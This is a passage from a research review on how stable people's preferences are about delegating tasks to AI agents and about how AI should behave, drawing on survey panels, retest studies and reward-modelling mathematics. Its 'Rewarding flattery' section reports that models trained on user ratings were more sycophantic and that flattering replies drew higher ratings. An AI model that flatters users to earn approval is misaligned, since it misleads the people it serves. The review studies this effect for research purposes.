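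However, only 9% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a right to override. Some people may have taken approval for granted. Others may not have thought about it. If so, a survey that asks about approval directly would find much more demand for it than one that leaves people to raise it themselves.

People who have just used an agent seem to care a lot about approving its actions, at least for email. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. For three advisory or low-stakes tasks, trust averaged between 3.85 and 3.95, and the wish to approve the agent's actions averaged between 2.50 and 2.85. When the agent drafted an email, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to approve rose to 4.65. The agent had not asked for the confirmation students wanted.

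Communication was near the top of the American ranking, but the students trusted an agent least with email. Both results could hold if people want an agent to write messages for them but not to send any they haven't seen. Twenty students are too few to settle this, but the possibility suggests that the landlord question is vague in another way, since writing to a landlord could mean drafting a message or sending one.

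### Six questionnaires in ten months

The most promising source of direct evidence is a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. It surveyed Americans six times, about two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information among the project's main interests. IWM's *Database API Reference* (2025) gives the wording of every question, including these:

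| Subject | Number of questions | Scale | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred level of AI help with writing, from a work email to a condolence card | 8 | 1–4 | All six |
| Comfort with delegating types of task, such as finding facts or managing emails | 7 | 1–5 | All six |
| Letting AI make decisions, including financial and medical ones | 10 | 1–5 | All six |
| Privacy and giving AI personal information | 10 | 1–7 | All six |
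| Letting AI act on one's behalf, from confirming appointments to choosing a medical treatment | 14 | 1–6 | Sixth only |

A researcher could apply Heise's three-wave model to the first four sets of questions to separate measurement error from true change in delegation preferences. The last set comes closest to the permissions a real agent needs. It includes whether AI may reply to private messages from friends or family. But IWM asked those questions only once, so its data can't show whether people's answers last.

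The codebook reports Cronbach's alpha for each scale, which reflects how closely people's views of different tasks are related, not how stable those views are. For the eight writing tasks, alpha rose from 0.81 in the first wave to 0.86 in the sixth. By the standard formula, this means the average correlation between two tasks rose from about 0.34 to 0.43. For comfort with delegating, the same calculation gives a rise from 0.39 to 0.48.

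Over time, people who wanted help with one kind of task became somewhat more likely to want it with the others. Perhaps they were forming a general view of delegation as they gained experience. People with more varied views may also have dropped out, or some people may have been bored by the sixth questionnaire and given the same answer to every question. Even a correlation of 0.43 leaves plenty of room for differences between tasks, so an agent couldn't reliably infer a tenant's view on birthday invitations from their view on formal letters.

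In the sixth wave, IWM asked people how their willingness to delegate had changed since the study began. Researchers could compare these answers with what the same people had said ten months earlier. If the two didn't match, companies would have reason to doubt that users notice when their permissions are out of date.

Some studies using the panel only compare different people with each other. Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen?*, found in the first wave that people wanted more help with writing if they considered AI more trustworthy or more humanlike, but not if they considered it more intelligent. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, set out a more useful test for stability, which compares each person with their own average. The aim is to see whether someone who finds their favourite AI more useful or less creepy than usual trusts it more two months later, and whether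 a rise in trust is followed by greater willingness to delegate.

### Who was left at the end

About half of the panel had dropped out by the sixth wave. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007, 768, 658, 611, 564 and 514 respondents across the six waves. IWM invited only first-wave participants to the later waves, so newcomers didn't replace those who left. Ehrhardt has only 434 respondents at the end, perhaps because that analysis follows people's favourite AI and so needs people who have one.

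Over the same period, the share of respondents who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. The rise could come from people taking up AI, from non-users dropping out more often than users, or from both, and the totals don't show which. In the first wave, about 766 people used AI and 241 did not. In the last, 459 did and 55 did not. If nobody started or stopped using AI, then 60% of users stayed in the panel but only 23% of non-users did. If both groups dropped out at the same rate, then about 123 of the original non-users stayed, and a net 68 people became users.

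The truth is probably between the two. Henestrosa's notes also mention excluding non-users who didn't intend to start, which would raise the share of users even if nobody changed.

Dropout matters here because AI users are likely to be more comfortable delegating tasks to AI than non-users. Suppose users rate their comfort at 3 on average and non-users at 2. If the share of users in the sample rises from 76% to 89% as people drop out, average comfort rises from 2.76 to 2.89 even if nobody changes their view. Researchers can avoid this by analysing only people who answered in every wave, and by checking whether those who left had answered differently at the start. But they can't recover the later views of people who left because they had grown tired of AI.

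*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a very small pilot, also followed people's views of AI over three waves. Participants came to see AI as more reliable but became less confident that their data were safe with it. The share who considered using AI professionally "not cheating" rose from 57% to 69%, then stayed at 70%. A tenant whose views changed this way might become more willing to let an AI agent draft messages but less willing to let it read the inbox. Because the sample was so small and these are again group averages, the results are more useful as a reason not to reduce "trust in AI" to a single score than as an estimate of how much any individual changed.

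### Retesting the people who had not changed

In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, Vo, Chen and Woode measured attitudes to AI in general rather than views on delegation. They surveyed 1,076 Australian adults in 2023 and 426 of them again six months later. They used two questionnaires, one with five items about fear and acceptance of AI and one with 20 items about its good and bad sides. The researchers describe test-retest reliability as strong overall, particularly for four of the five items and 12 of the 20.

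Vo and colleagues calculated reliability only among participants whose attitudes were stable, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many people keep the same attitudes to AI. The restriction is sensible for testing a questionnaire, because a good questionnaire should give a different result when a person has really changed, and that difference shouldn't be counted as error.

Suppose half of people have a stable attitude, and their answers six months apart correlate at 0.8. The other half change their attitude, and their answers correlate at 0.4. If both halves' answers have the same average and spread, the overall correlation is 0.6. A study that tested only the first half would report 0.8, which would correctly describe the questionnaire's reliability. But a company that used this figure to decide how long to rely on its users' answers would be far too confident in them.

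The results are also weaker than the word "strong" suggests, because eight of the 20 items fell short even under these favourable conditions. And 60% of the original participants didn't return, so the stable group was a subset of an already selected sample.

Even if people's attitudes to AI are stable, the permissions they give it might not be. Wheeler and colleagues' main analysis found no detectable relationship between people's general attitude to AI and how much of a task they wanted to delegate, after accounting for their trust in the agent for that task and several other factors. General attitudes may still affect delegation by influencing trust. But if a tenant has already said how far they trust an agent to deal with their landlord, asking whether they like AI would apparently add little to a prediction of how much they want to delegate.

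### A steady headline

National polls have tracked opinion of AI for longer than any of these studies. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026 the figure was 52%. This is little evidence of change, because with 5,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of about two points. Gallup, which asks different questions, reported less favorable attitudes in 2026.

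As with the 100 imaginary tenants, steady totals don't show how many people changed their answers. Pew recruits from a standing panel and may well have asked some of the same people both times, but finding out how many switched would require comparing each person's two answers.

The polls are also a poor guide to what people will delegate to AI because they measure general feelings about it. A tenant who is more concerned than excited about AI, mostly because of jobs or elections, can still let an AI agent deal with the landlord every week.

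### When people have to decide

People's choices may differ from their stated preferences when they actually have to delegate a decision. Hüholt (2026) found significantly higher demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human, although earlier research had suggested that people generally dislike algorithms making moral decisions.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from Wheeler and colleagues' survey, in which people trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale). The tasks were very different, but people may also prefer to delegate to something they trust less. Someone who wants to avoid a painful choice may prefer to leave it to a machine, even if they believe a human would choose better. IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), a summary of Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, reports that people often see AI as less trustworthy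 and riskier than human experts but still prefer it in certain situations.

A refusal can also have little to do with AI, because some people dislike giving up control to anyone. In two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and the other about forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf asked participants separately about delegating decisions to an AI and to a human, with money at stake. A tenant who wouldn't let even a human assistant write to the landlord is unlikely to change their mind about an AI agent on hearing that it makes very few mistakes. The experiments don't test whether someone would make the same choice again next month, but a retest of the landlord question could also ask about both an agent and a human assistant. If a tenant's answers about both changed, the change would probably not be about AI.

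Records of real use cover longer periods. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for newer users.

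Many experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. In a survey that measured only whether people "require approval", this would look like a large loosening of their preferences, but they may have wanted the same amount of control as before and found a less tedious way to keep it.

The figures can't show how much any one user changed. People who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it, which leaves the more trusting users in the experienced group, just as non-users seem to have left the IWM panel. The agent also improved over time, and clicking "approve" hundreds of times is annoying enough that even people who want to review each action may give up. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in programming than in correspondence, since people can usually undo a bad change to a file but can't take back an email to a landlord.

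### Learning about the agent

If people become more willing to delegate, it can be hard to tell from outside whether their values have changed or they have just learned what the agent can do. Suppose each message an agent writes saves a tenant 10 minutes, but a bad message takes three hours of apologies and phone calls to fix. Delegating saves time overall if fewer than 1 message in 18 is bad, because at 1 in 18 the repairs take an average of 10 minutes per message (180 / 18), which cancels the saving.

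The tenant starts with a cautious guess, as if they had already seen ten messages and one was bad, and refuses to delegate. They then try the agent under supervision and see nine good messages in a row. This lowers their estimate to 1 bad message in 19, so they agree to delegate. Their delegation preference has really changed, but they still put the same value on their time and on avoiding trouble with the landlord.

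If one of the nine messages is bad, the estimate rises to 2 in 19 and the tenant keeps refusing. If they also stop using the agent, they will never find out whether it improves. So two tenants with the same values and the same agent could end up with opposite, very stable preferences because of one early message. Stability alone wouldn't show that either was well informed.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) tested a system that helps people coordinate with others, for example by assigning time slots and working out the next step. Participants' average comfort with delegating the planning rose from about 5 to about 6.5 on a seven-point scale after they used it. One participant intervened more at first, but was ready to let the system act alone once it had proved consistent. Participants may have given higher ratings to please the researchers. The increase also concerns one system that apparently worked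 well, so it is little evidence of how people would react to one that didn't.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) studied changes within a single session. Fifty-six people each completed seven tasks in which an AI answered a question about a video of everyday activities. After each answer, they rated their trust and said how much they would delegate. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of their choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% interval 7 to 31).

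People's preferences can change so much from one video to the next that they seem to reflect a judgement about the AI's latest answer more than deep values. But people gave the two ratings within moments of each other and may have treated them as almost the same question, which would make the link between the ratings look stronger than it is. They also only said what they would delegate, without actually delegating anything.

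Wheeler and colleagues' survey allows a rough comparison of beliefs and values. Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, while each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted 0.16 points more automation of it. However, people answered in a single sitting, and the link with past use could mean that people keen to delegate try AI sooner.

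Ehrhardt's thesis suggests that learning doesn't explain all of people's preferences. According to IWM's summary, trust and acceptance don't automatically lead people to delegate, and the decisive factor is a fundamental willingness to hand responsibility to a technical system. This willingness sounds more like a lasting disposition than an estimate of how often an agent makes mistakes. It may explain why two people who agree that an agent is reliable still disagree about whether it should answer a friend's message.

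Learning seems to explain the changes observed so far better than a shift in values does, because the changes followed experience with a particular system and some happened too quickly for values to have shifted. The case for learning is weaker for tasks such as emotional support, where people may object to delegating the task at all. None of these studies measured beliefs and values separately in the same people over several months.

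Researchers could tell whether tenants are learning about the agent or changing their values by asking them the landlord question each month, along with how many bad messages in a hundred they would tolerate before withdrawing permission. If tenants are learning about the agent, their permissions should change with its record while the number they tolerate stays roughly the same. If their values are changing, that number should change too, even among tenants whose agent has performed the same as before. A few tenants will probably say that no error rate would be low enough, and more experience is unlikely to change their answer.

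## What happens when people are asked again how an AI should decide or behave?

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements ask people which of two decisions is right or which of two answers is better, but rarely what the AI may do. A few research teams have asked the same people such questions again, in one case up to twenty times. These studies bear more directly on AI than retests of gambles or political opinions do, but the evidence is still indirect because participants judged how an AI should decide or behave, not whether to put it in charge.

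### Two patients and one kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. This choice is relevant to AI because other researchers have used survey answers to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchanges.

Participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the list of characteristics so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair and copy their earlier answer. They expected almost everyone to agree on three of these pairs and opinions to differ on the other three.

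| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
| People analysed (at least 300 of 600 answers) | 19 | 52 |
| What participants knew about each patient | Decades of life gained, children, drinks per day before diagnosis, past serious crimes | Years of life gained, elderly dependents, years waiting, working hours after the transplant, weight |
| Appearances of each repeated pair | Once per session | Twice per session |
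| Stability on the easy pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Stability on the hard pairs | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

Stability here means how often a person picked the patient they chose more often overall. Hardly anybody changed their answer on the easy pairs. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results give a range of 10–14% for the four pairs that really divided people. On two of the hard pairs in the first study, more than three quarters of the answers favoured the same patient. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

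These departure rates are not directly comparable with the 73% to 77% agreement in studies of money, imaginary lives and political candidates, although they look better. As with error rates, a departure rate of *d* means that two answers disagree with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*), so departure rates of 10%, 14% and 20% correspond to disagreement rates of 18%, 24% and 32%.

The formula assumes that everyone departs equally often. People differ a lot, which lowers the average disagreement by twice the variance in their departure rates. On one hard pair in the second study, departures averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so disagreement is 2 × (0.14 − 0.14² − 0.14²), or about 20%. Two answers to that pair therefore agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than in the other studies.

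### Slips and close calls

Accidental choices explain little of the switching. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. On one hard pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

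The better explanation is that, in some pairs, people only slightly preferred one patient over the other. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each characteristic, then calculated a score for each patient. On the hard pairs, people's choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). Smith and Stephenson expected the same instability among survey respondents near the dividing line.

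A person who has no preference between two patients may pick a different one each time while following the same rule. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the patients themselves would care which one was picked.

### The larger study

In 2025, Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study that recruited 1,410 people and described each patient by eight characteristics. Participants took part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Every session showed participants the same six pairs of patients twice. In the two easiest pairs, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

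The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions. They gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone did so equally often, two answers from the same person to the same pair would differ 11% to 32% of the time.

The stability score overstates the consistency of people who answered only a few times. Someone who gave six answers, the number collected over three sessions, and tossed a coin for each would on average seem to give a "usual" answer 66% of the time. With twenty answers, the figure would be 59%. So the percentages in the two kidney studies are not strictly comparable, even though the score is defined the same way in both.

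Dropout is a bigger worry. Of the 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed three sessions and only 132 completed all five. People who return for a third 22-minute session on kidney patients are probably more careful than those who don't, so the public's preferences may well be less stable than these figures suggest. Everybody saw each repeated pair twice in the first session, so comparing the first-session consistency of people who later left with that of people who stayed could help test this.

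### Comparing one session with another

Six pairs are too few to show much about how a person decides in general, so both teams also used the other answers. For each person and session, they trained a small statistical model to predict the person's choices from the patients' characteristics. They then checked how often each person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice in new pairs.

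In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of new pairs, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. People seem to resemble their earlier selves only slightly more than they resemble other people.

That comparison is unfair to the participants, though, because the models of the same person each learned from one session of about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all their sessions. Models trained on so few answers differ partly by chance. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed rule that never made a mistake, the session models still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could therefore occur without the person changing or making an error.

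The rest may not be a change of mind either. Occasional mistakes also make the models less accurate, and the fixed rule made none. A better benchmark would be a simulated person with fixed weights who makes mistakes as often as the real participants, but neither team reports one.

Keswani and colleagues corrected the agreement between session models for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This is some evidence that preferences really changed, because random error shouldn't depend on the time between sessions. But that time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

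### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their session models:

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Session models | How the person's rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | Stable | Stable | Simple at first, then simpler |
| 2 | 49 | Stable | Unstable | More complex than in group 1, then simpler |
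| 3 | 55 | Unstable | Stable | Complex throughout |
| 4 | 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Complex throughout, with shifting weights |

A simple rule here is one that relies on few characteristics. The researchers split the participants at the median, so about half count as unstable on each measure, however stable people are in general.

The shifting weights in group 4 are weaker evidence than they appear. The total shift rose steeply from session to session (a correlation of 0.74), but the measure adds up squared changes, so it cannot fall and would rise even for someone whose estimated weights only fluctuated around the same point.

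Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in group 4 than in group 1. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model which they trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. These gaps are partly due to how they defined the groups, because inconsistent answers are harder to predict whatever their cause.

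Predictions for group 4 got worse with time for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second just missed statistical significance. The decline again suggests some true change, but it was small. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies that errors rose by at most about 4 points between the 10th and the 240th later question.

### Tired or wiser?

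Groups 1 and 2 relied on fewer characteristics as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and considered only what mattered most to them, in which case an AI should learn from their earlier, fuller judgements. They also suggest that people may instead have worked out what they cared about through practice, which would make their later answers better. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

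People's choices could at least narrow down why their rules become simpler. If the cause is ordinary tiredness, it should build up over the 60 pairs in a session and mostly disappear in the two days before the next, so a person's rule should become complex again at the start of each session. Learning should carry over between sessions, and people's two answers to the same pair within a session should agree more often in later sessions. Boredom with the whole study would be harder to distinguish from learning because it also carries over.

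One result in the appendix slightly supports fatigue or boredom as the explanation. After the fifth session, people rated how much each characteristic had influenced them. In groups 1 and 2, these ratings differed most from the weights implied by their choices, probably because people rated more characteristics as important than they actually used. Someone who had learned to care only about years of life gained should be able to say so in their ratings. But the difference between groups was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and there was no clear difference when the researchers compared rankings instead.

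In either case, stable answers are a poor sign of careful thought. A participant who always chose the patient with more years to gain, without reading the rest, would give almost perfectly stable answers, and so would a tenant who refused every permission without reading it.

### Comparing chatbot answers again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of the kind of judgement developers use to train chatbots. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each. A language model had written both answers, one with access to stored facts about the person and one without.

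Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Agreement by chance would be somewhat below 50%, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same, which counted as a change.

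The researchers then trained and tested their model without the slight preferences. It makes sense that stronger preferences are more stable, and the kidney studies suggest the same. But with 75 comparisons from ten people, a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Wishes written down in 2023

People seem far steadier when they describe in general terms how an AI should behave. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences of instructions for an ideal AI, and 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* about 22 months later. By then, the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used it had fallen from 19% to 2%. Yet 92% agreed that their old instructions still represented their preferences.

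About 92% of participants endorsed the old statement, but 46.8% edited it when given the chance, so at least 39% did both. Some only tidied the wording. Others softened a rule, dropped it or made it depend on the situation.

*PRISM-X* describes the edits as small. People added, deleted or replaced 121 characters on average. That is about one sentence, which is not trivial in a text of two to five sentences. The character count is also a poor measure of an edit's importance. Adding "not" to "You may write to my landlord" reverses the meaning but changes only four characters, including the space.

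The 92% is probably too high as a measure of stability, because participants saw their old answer and only had to find it acceptable. Suppose 70% would have written much the same thing in 2025, and three quarters of the rest still found their old answer acceptable. Then 92.5% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75) would endorse their old answer. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, especially at the end of an experiment that took 52 minutes on average, and choice blindness could raise endorsement further.

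General words make agreement even easier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Similarly, someone who wanted a helpful AI in 2023 may still want one two years later but mean something else by it.

The comparison of topics has a similar problem. An AI model sorted the wishes in the 2023 and 2025 texts into 20 groups, and only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. But more than half of the 2025 texts were unedited texts from 2023, and a new wish would appear only if someone added it.

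In a better test, half the participants would write new instructions before seeing their old ones. The researchers could also show some people a stranger's statement. If 80% of them agreed that a stranger's request for an honest, polite and unbiased AI represented their preferences, the 92% would be much weaker evidence that preferences are stable.

### Several favourites in one sitting

The same participants were much less consistent about particular AI models. In each of four trials, they talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They then ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100.

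The option people ranked first was also the one they rated highest 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% if they had answered at random. They had no time to change their minds between the two. Some of the mismatches may come from tied ratings or careless answers. Others may arise because ranking and rating direct attention to different things, as choosing between bets and pricing them do. If the method makes this much difference within minutes, a retest months later with a different method could easily exaggerate how much people's preferences have changed.

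Behaviour matched these judgements even less. The model that people spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Their stated preferences may still be accurate, because participants were instructed to talk to all four models, and someone may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them. For example, a tenant who sends an agent ten messages about one letter to the landlord may be correcting its mistakes.

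*PRISM-X* tests for lasting individual tastes without showing people any old answers. The researchers trained one model to adapt to each person's ratings from 2023, and another on everyone's ratings together. After seeing one response from each model, people chose the personal model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%. On the 100-point scale, the personal model scored only 1.5 points higher.

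So ratings from 2023 still seem to contain a little information about what a particular person would like in 2025. The lead may be small because individual tastes had mostly changed, because people share most of their tastes, or because the training learned little about individuals from noisy ratings.

A fourth model received a written description of the person. For some participants, the description covered only facts such as age and work, while for others it also summarised their 2023 preferences. People chose this model in 17.7% of trials, less often than an ordinary model given no information about them (22.0%). This probably had more to do with the length of its answers than with outdated preferences, because its answers were the shortest and people strongly favoured longer ones.

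### Rewarding flattery

People's particular choices can also conflict systematically with their general wishes. *PRISM-X* used a language model to grade the chatbots' replies for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unearned flattery. The two models trained on people's ratings scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the others on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating from users about 2.3 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for reply length and three other traits. Concrete, specific content was more strongly linked to higher ratings, at 4.9 points.

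The themes of the same people's written instructions included honesty and impartiality. Participants may not have noticed the flattery or may have mistaken it for friendliness. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't prove that flattery raised the ratings.

A person might prefer the flattering answer and also ask for an honest AI every time they are tested. Retesting wouldn't resolve that conflict, and a developer would still have to decide which preference to follow.

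### How people want an AI to learn about them

*PRISM-X* also asked people what an AI should be allowed to learn from. This is a data-sharing preference, and comes closer than the rest of the study to asking for permission. Participants judged six methods by how useful they would be, how much control they would leave and how comfortable they would feel. The table shows the average of these three judgements, from 0 to 100:

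| What the AI learns from | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the person wrote | Active | 76 |
| The person's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and similar facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | Passive | 36 |

Active methods, which use what people deliberately tell the AI, averaged 74, while passive methods, which infer preferences from other data, averaged 53. Chat history scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving people in control.

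People may exaggerate how useful their history would be to an AI. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the model had ordinary instructions to use its memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer that used them in 39% of comparisons and the answer without them in 42%. When the model was told to include personal facts wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

The methods that people find most acceptable rely on their own statements and ratings, which are not always consistent. This is a problem for developers, but it does not justify switching to cameras, because an AI that asks can ask again, whereas a person may never learn what an AI has inferred from their face. The participants had just spent most of an hour rating AI models, so they may have favoured ratings partly out of familiarity. They answered these questions only once, so nobody knows how stable their answers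 are.

### Lasting wishes and changing choices

How can 92% of people stand by a general statement for two years when they often change their choice between two answers within days? Part of the explanation is that a person with fixed wishes will still make unsteady choices when the options are close. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the option with the higher score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

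where *g* is the gap between the two scores. Suppose a tenant's wishes never change, and the tenant compares three pairs of letters that an agent has drafted to the landlord:

| Gap between the letters' scores | Chance of choosing the better one | Chance of the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

The tenant's answers look almost perfectly stable on the first pair and almost random on the third. The kidney studies show a similar pattern: answers were 99% stable on the easy pairs and much less stable on the hard ones. Unfortunately for developers, Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are also the most informative about where a person draws the line.

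A general wish also leaves open how to apply it. A tenant who asks an AI to "be polite but get to the point" in a letter about a broken boiler could want it to begin with a compliment one day and not the next, while still wanting the letter to be both polite and direct.

But the difference in stability between general wishes and particular choices is probably smaller than it appears from the figures. Participants in *PRISM-X* saw their old statement, while people who chose between chatbot answers or between kidney patients did not see their old choices. Research on end-of-life wishes also found little support for such a difference. General wishes for AI probably do last longer than particular choices, but no study has tested both in the same people with their earlier answers hidden.

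### Whether the AI should decide at all

None of these studies asked the same people twice whether an AI may act for them. The kidney participants chose between patients, but didn't say whether software should make that choice, recommend a patient or have no role. In *PRISM-X*, people judged AI models as conversation partners, and a participant could enjoy talking to a model but still refuse to let it send an email for them.

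People's views on what the right decision is can easily be separate from their views on who should make it. One person may be certain which patient should get a kidney but still insist that a doctor decide. Another may find the choice impossible and be glad to leave it to a machine. If the second person were asked again, their choice of patient would look unstable, but their preference for letting a machine decide might not change at all.

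Researchers could test why people change their minds about an AI's role by asking, after each repeated pair of patients, whether an AI should decide alone, recommend a patient or take no part. If people changed this answer mainly when the choice between patients was close, their preferences about the AI's role would seem to depend on how sure they were about the choice itself. If they changed it just as often when the choice was easy, they would more likely be unsure about the AI.

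## How does instability limit what a model can learn?

A company could teach an AI agent to write to a landlord by showing tenants pairs of draft letters and training a model to predict which one they pick. People often pick differently when asked again, and Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney study that AI models made more errors on people with unstable answers. The effect on a model depends on the cause of the instability. If people make random mistakes, the model mainly needs more data, but old or slanted answers can leave it confidently wrong no matter how many answers it has.

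Most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematics, from simulations in which researchers deliberately reverse or shift answers, and from an experiment with gambles. Only one study, on data permissions for AI agents, concerns people's preferences about what AI may do for them.

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks A over B depends on the gap between the two options' scores, *u*A and *u*B:

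P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*A − *u*B)))

The scores come from a neural network called a reward model. For each recorded choice, developers calculate a loss, −log P(chosen option), which is small if the network gave the chosen option a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. An answer's score is then how much more probable it has become since training began.

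Suppose a tenant compares the same formal letter and friendly letter 100 times and picks the formal one 60 times. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 60%, so the fitted gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Three very different tenants would get this gap:

| Tenant | What happened | Fitted gap | Better letter now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | Leaned slightly towards the formal letter throughout | 0.41 | Formal, but it hardly matters |
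| Inattentive | Always wanted the formal letter, but tapped at random 80% of the time | 0.41 | Formal |
| Changed their mind | Picked the formal letter 60 times, then the friendly one 40 times | 0.41 | Friendly |

The model would choose the wrong letter only for the third tenant. But it also underestimates how much the inattentive tenant cares about tone, which matters when the agent has to weigh tone against something else, such as length.

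A person might have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes someone who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The average is about 53, which looks like a lukewarm opinion, but the person probably had no opinion about the reply.

### How well could a perfect model do?

Suppose a tenant has a fixed preference but each answer is independently wrong with probability *e*. A model that always gives the tenant's true preference will match a new answer with probability 1 − *e*, a limit called the noise ceiling. The table compares this ceiling with retest agreement, which is calculated from the formula linking agreement to error. The last two columns cover remedies for error.

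| Error rate | Perfect model matches a fresh answer | Two answers match each other | Majority of three answers is wrong | Data needed after noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 2.8% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 10.4% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 60% | 52% | 35.2% | 25 times |

A perfect model's prediction matches a tenant's next answer more often than the tenant's last answer does, because the tenant can make a mistake in either answer, whereas only the next answer can be mistaken when it is compared with the model's prediction. Retest agreement is therefore a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it.

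*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used people's consistency in repeating their own answers as a benchmark for language models. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and language models then answered survey questions in their place. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, people repeated 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks. A model that had a person's interview and other survey answers matched 72.8% of that person's answers. Another model, which the researchers also trained on other people's answers to the same questions, matched 75.2%.

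The 72.8% is 92% of the retest figure, but that ratio understates how much is left to learn. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, so the model covered only about two thirds of the distance from that guess to the retest figure. The true ceiling is also higher. If each person gives each answer with a fixed probability, the ceiling lies between the retest agreement of 79.5% and its square root, 89.2%, and the model would have reached between 82% and 92% of what was possible. The same caution applies to a set of simulated people in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which matched 71.7% of answers, or about 88% of the human retest benchmark.

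The interviews and survey answers didn't improve predictions for economic games with real money. This is not very surprising, because a person's results on such tasks often differ substantially when they repeat them.

### Learning despite random mistakes

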